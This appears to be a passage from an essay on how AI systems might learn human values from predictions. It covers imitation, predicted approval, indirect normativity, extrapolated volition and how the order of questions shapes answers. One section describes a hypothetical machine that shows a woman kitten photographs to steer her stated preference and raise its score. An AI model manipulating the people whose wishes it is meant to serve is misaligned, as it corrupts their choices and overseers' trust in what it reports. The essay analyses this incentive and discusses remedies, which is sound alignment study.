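Predictions of what a person would say can cover situations the person has never faced. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, says that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. A machine that learned only from his past behaviour would have no evidence of this preference. Data about other people can sometimes help. Spotify, for example, uses such data to predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will like. But there are no records of how anyone responded to a new technology or an unprecedented catastrophe, and a more capable machine has to judge more outcomes of this kind.

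If the woman found a scorpion by her bed, she would jump back and ask someone to take it away. Her policy includes that response even though no record of her life does, so predicting it adds information that the record lacks. But the prediction doesn't settle how her wants lead to her actions, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knew her whole policy and still couldn't determine that.

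De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring some of a person's values from others. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values health. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. With only one such thing, x, this comes to

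V(o) = r(o) + [V(x) − V(not-x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not-o)]

where the probabilities are the person's own. Suppose the woman values a sting at −100 and no sting at 0, has nothing against scorpions in themselves, and thinks a scorpion in the room would raise her chance of a sting from 0 to 0.2. Then its value to her is −100 × 0.2 = −20.

This explains why she would want the scorpion gone, but it assumes that people value things sensibly as means to other things, which is an assumption about the planner. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health.

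### From copying a person to improving on one

The simplest way to use predictions is to imitate the person. Suppose the woman is out, the neighbour's cat is scratching at the office door, and a machine controls the lock. The machine predicts what she would do if she were working the lock herself, and does that. It also copies her mistakes, so if she would open the door out of compulsion, the machine opens it too. And it can't do much that she couldn't, because a prediction of what she would do with a machine's speed and knowledge would no longer be about her as she is.

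Another approach uses predicted approval. The machine predicts how highly she would rate each option if she thought it over, and takes the highest-rated one. She might give 6 to opening the door, 4 to keeping it shut and 9 to phoning the neighbour, which would never have occurred to her. Developers who train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers use a rough version of this. A machine with enough options may find one that she would rate highly for a bad reason, such as a misleading description. The machine could also predict badly, since simulations of real people still get many answers wrong, but the harder problems remain even if every prediction is right.

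Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) moves much further from the actual person. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a way to work out what to value instead of a list of values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function that scores whole possible worlds by how good a person would judge them to be after an idealised process of reflection.

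As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) explains, Christiano's version starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which it can think for centuries about what is good. The machine then adopts whatever utility function the simulated person settles on. Nobody has to run the simulation for this to be a precise definition, just as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ is definite though nobody could count them. A machine could reason about either result without computing it in full. Christiano says that, as far as he knows, his proposal was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he doesn't think it adequately solves the problem of controlling AI.

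*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky doesn't think that giving Fred box A would help him, because Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense Fred's volition.

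Extrapolating a volition can involve more than correcting someone's factual beliefs. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve and sincerely explains that Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. In his full proposal, an AI system would work out what everyone would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agree.

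The four proposals ask different questions about Fred, and don't all give him the same box.

| Proposal | What the machine predicts | What it does with the answer | Fred gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | What he would do in its place | Does the same | Box A |
| Predicted approval | How he would rate each option | Takes the option with the highest rating | Box A if he rates them before opening the boxes, box B if he does so afterwards |
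| Indirect normativity | What utility function he would settle on after centuries of thought | Maximises it | Box B, if he still cares about diamonds |
| Extrapolated volition | What he would want if he knew more, thought faster and so on | Acts on it, if it fits with what others would want | Box B |

### Two interviews with the same woman

Fred's case is easy because one missing fact explains his mistake, and he would thank anyone who supplied it. Now suppose a machine has to decide on the woman's behalf whether to put a cat flap in the office door. It can predict perfectly what she would say at the end of any interview. It considers two interviews that differ only in the order in which they give her two facts, that a cat would be company on long afternoons and that it would interrupt her when she had a deadline.

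Let her support for the plan be a number between −1 and 1, starting at 0. She endorses the plan if her support ends above 0 and rejects it if it ends below 0. Suppose hearing about the benefits moves her support halfway from its current value to 1, and hearing about the costs moves it halfway to −0.8.

| Interview | Start | After the first part | After the second part | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
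| Benefits, then costs | 0 | 0.5 | −0.15 | No |
| Costs, then benefits | 0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | Yes |

Both predictions are correct, and each interview has one answer. But there is no single answer to what she would say if asked until someone chooses an interview, and knowing both answers isn't enough to choose one. When it was unclear how the cat would get into the room, the questioner could say which entrance he meant. Here the designer means whichever interview would bring out what she really wants, but he can't identify that interview without already knowing something about what she wants.

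More time to think may not lead her to a single answer, because that depends on how she weighs what she hears. If she went on hearing about the benefits and the costs in turn, her support would eventually alternate between 0.4 after the benefits and −0.2 after the costs. However long this continued, her answer would still depend on what she had heard last. If instead she gave equal weight to everything she had heard, her support would end at 0.1 and she would say yes after either interview.

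The machine could average the two interviews, but the result depends on the weights, as with the cat's three ways into the room. Equal weights give 0.075, so the flap goes in. Putting three-quarters of the weight on the interview that ends with the costs gives about −0.04, so the flap doesn't go in.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who once leaned towards defining value by what an idealised self would value, sees two difficulties with letting her choose the interview. First, she may be as torn about how to decide as she is about cats. Second, asking an idealised version of her instead is circular, like telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to choose one by voting with the best method. Her approval of the interview afterwards would not be enough either, because a process that could persuade her of almost anything could probably persuade her that it had been a good process.

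Carlsmith accepts that there is a fact about what a person would do in each fully specified situation, but he doubts that these responses all carry out one plan for working out what she values. To read them that way, someone has to decide which responses were part of the plan and which were noise or mistakes. Deciding this is very close to dividing her policy into a planner and a reward function.

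### Evidence that the way of asking matters

The numbers in the two interviews are invented, but psychologists have found many effects of this kind. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people assembled their preferences when asked, instead of looking up a stored ranking. In a well-known example, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the two descriptions were equivalent. Preferences also varied with whether people chose between options, rated them or put a price on them. The wording and order of survey questions have similar effects.

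It is harder to say how many people's answers such effects change. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of one randomly chosen group accept a treatment when it is described by its survival rate, and 50 per cent of another accept it when it is described by its death rate. Because the groups were chosen at random, the difference between them implies that at least about 30 per cent of people would answer differently under the two descriptions. The experiment doesn't show who those people are, and up to half of people might accept the treatment under both descriptions.

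Some changes last beyond the interview. Kanwal and Tran describe studies in which people valued an option more highly after choosing it and the rejected one less highly. This happened most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. They conclude that eliciting a preference affects how it forms. If so, asking the woman about the cat flap may help to create the opinion that the machine was meant to find. But most people already know whether they want scorpions in the bedroom, so an interviewer would probably get the same answer regardless of order.

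### The trouble with ideal advisers

Philosophers had already used similar counterfactuals to define what is good for a person. Rosati (1995) calls the resulting theories "Ideal Advisor" views, and discusses versions that Henry Sidgwick suggested and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed. On these views, what is good for the woman is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to pursue. This adviser knows what it would be like to live each of her possible lives, and so can apparently compare lives that the actual woman cannot.

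Rosati argues against such accounts, partly because it is hard to construct a single point of view from which to judge all those lives. Suppose a person could spend her life running a noisy cat sanctuary or writing in silence. Someone who had come to love the sanctuary might no longer be able to appreciate the silence, and someone with no attachment to either life might not know what either was like. David Sobel (not the Sobel that Sobel sequences are named after) called a related problem "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, so the advice of her fully informed self would change too, leaving her with many advisers who might disagree.

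It isn't clear what full information should include. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing before reading it, but would regard it as an insight afterward. A designer gets different answers depending on whether the adviser's education includes the novel, and calling the adviser "fully informed" in both cases doesn't settle which answer is right.

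Fred's plan to murder Steve raises the same problem. Yudkowsky removes Fred's hatred and keeps his belief that hatred doesn't justify killing. Almost everyone would agree with that choice. But as Carlsmith points out about a similar case, a malicious desire and the wish not to have it are both desires, so favoring the second requires some further reason.

Designers may make such choices without noticing. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the simulated brain in Christiano's proposal should ever be hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, but removing it might weaken the brain's sympathy for others, since sympathy partly depends on one's own capacity to suffer. This seemingly technical choice is therefore an ethical one, and it could change the result over hundreds of simulated years.

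### When there is nobody familiar left to ask

This strategy was appealing because predictions about the woman seem to have definite answers, but it becomes less appealing as the imagined person becomes less like her. It is fairly precise to ask what she would do if a cat came in at three. Asking what she would want if she knew everything is more like asking what Caesar would have done in Korea, because there are many ways to give someone that much knowledge, and they may produce people who want different things.

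Yudkowsky recognises this. He makes Fred a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, then imagines using Fred's volition to work out what the code of a safe AI system should be. Fred would need years of education, and Yudkowsky thinks Freds who took different paths would probably write different systems. He doubts that today's Fred would recognise any of them. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred would readily agree with a wish at a short distance once someone explained it, but would find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

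Carlsmith gives an extreme example, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons it can't explain to him, and says creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It started out as Carlsmith, and he would agree with it if he went through the same changes. But he can't tell whether it has seen something important or has become an alien. If we enlarged the mind of a dog or an ant in a similar way, few people would think the result had much authority over what the dog or ant really wants.

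### A machine that influences its own instructions

A machine may also gain by influencing the answers it collects. Suppose it will interview the woman tomorrow about whether she likes cats, and will then earn points for doing what she says she wants. As before, it can earn 100 points by letting the cat in if she says she likes cats, and at best 0 if she says she doesn't. After a neutral interview, she has a 50 per cent chance of saying she likes them, so the machine's expected score is 50 points. If it opens with photographs of kittens, the chance rises to 90 per cent and the expected score to 90. It will therefore show her the photographs, even if it predicts perfectly what she would have said without them.

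In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when machines that learn their values have this sort of incentive, and describes an "indifferent" agent that doesn't. One way to make the machine in the example indifferent is to give it an extra 100 points whenever she says she dislikes cats. It then expects 100 points whatever she says, so it gains nothing from the photographs. But it has no reason to avoid influencing her by accident.

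A different solution is for the machine to always act on what she would have said the day before anyone switched it on, since nothing it does now can change who she was then. This is an advantage of predictions over actual answers. However, nobody could check the prediction directly, and her tastes may change for good reasons. If she grew fond of the neighbour's cat over the following year, the machine would keep shutting it out because it would still be acting on her old preferences.

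Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, so designers should try to govern that influence instead of treating preferences as fixed. Among other things, they want changes in a person's values to be ones she endorses on reflection, and they want limits on manipulation. These aims are sensible, but designers would still have to say what kind of reflection counts, which is the same problem the two interviews raised.

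### Acting only where the answers agree

Yudkowsky partly anticipates these problems by limiting what the system does with uncertain answers. When a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or contradict one another, it should leave options open. If they are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. It should also need much stronger agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky wouldn't push people to fill their lives with it, but he would stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

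For the woman, this could mean that the machine predicts ten different interviews and acts only where they all agree, just as rival accounts of what she wants could agree about the heating but not the cat. If she would want the cat flap in only five interviews, the machine would leave the flap to her. Someone still has to choose the ten interviews, and including one with a sufficiently manipulative interviewer could destroy the agreement about the heating. Doing nothing about the flap also has an effect, since the cat stays outside in the meantime.

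Another reply is to ask only about familiar situations, as Steiner also proposed in order to avoid cases where models of a person disagree. Yudkowsky similarly advises people helping a friend not to extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers learning a reward function only for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Christiano later said he would rather consult people very similar to those who will actually exist, because very alien ones would be hard to predict and might behave strangely. He also suggested improving a person's situation in small steps, each of which the person would approve from the step before. He calls deferring to an idealised self a useful heuristic but not a workable definition of what is good, and says that even the simplest steps involve value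 judgements.

Small steps help most when something is plainly wrong with her situation, for example if she is exhausted or rushed. They don't remove the effects of order, because the steps can also come in different orders. Whether her answer stays the same across the reasonable ways of asking is a better test than whether the situation is familiar. The woman has never found a scorpion in her bedroom, but she would want it gone however anyone asked. Her answer about the flap still depends on the interview, even though she has met plenty of cats.

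Some defenders of extrapolation are content with more than one answer. One commenter imagined a thousand copies of Christiano living together comfortably and debating the future until a large majority agreed on a plan. He accepted that slightly different versions of this process might lead to very different futures, but said he would be fairly happy with one picked at random. Choosing at random is reasonable if the main aim is to avoid disaster, and Carlsmith likewise doubts that many of his possible selves would want to fill the universe with helium. It is less helpful for deciding whether to install the cat flap, because the person would install it in five of the ten interviews, and picking one at random amounts to tossing a coin.
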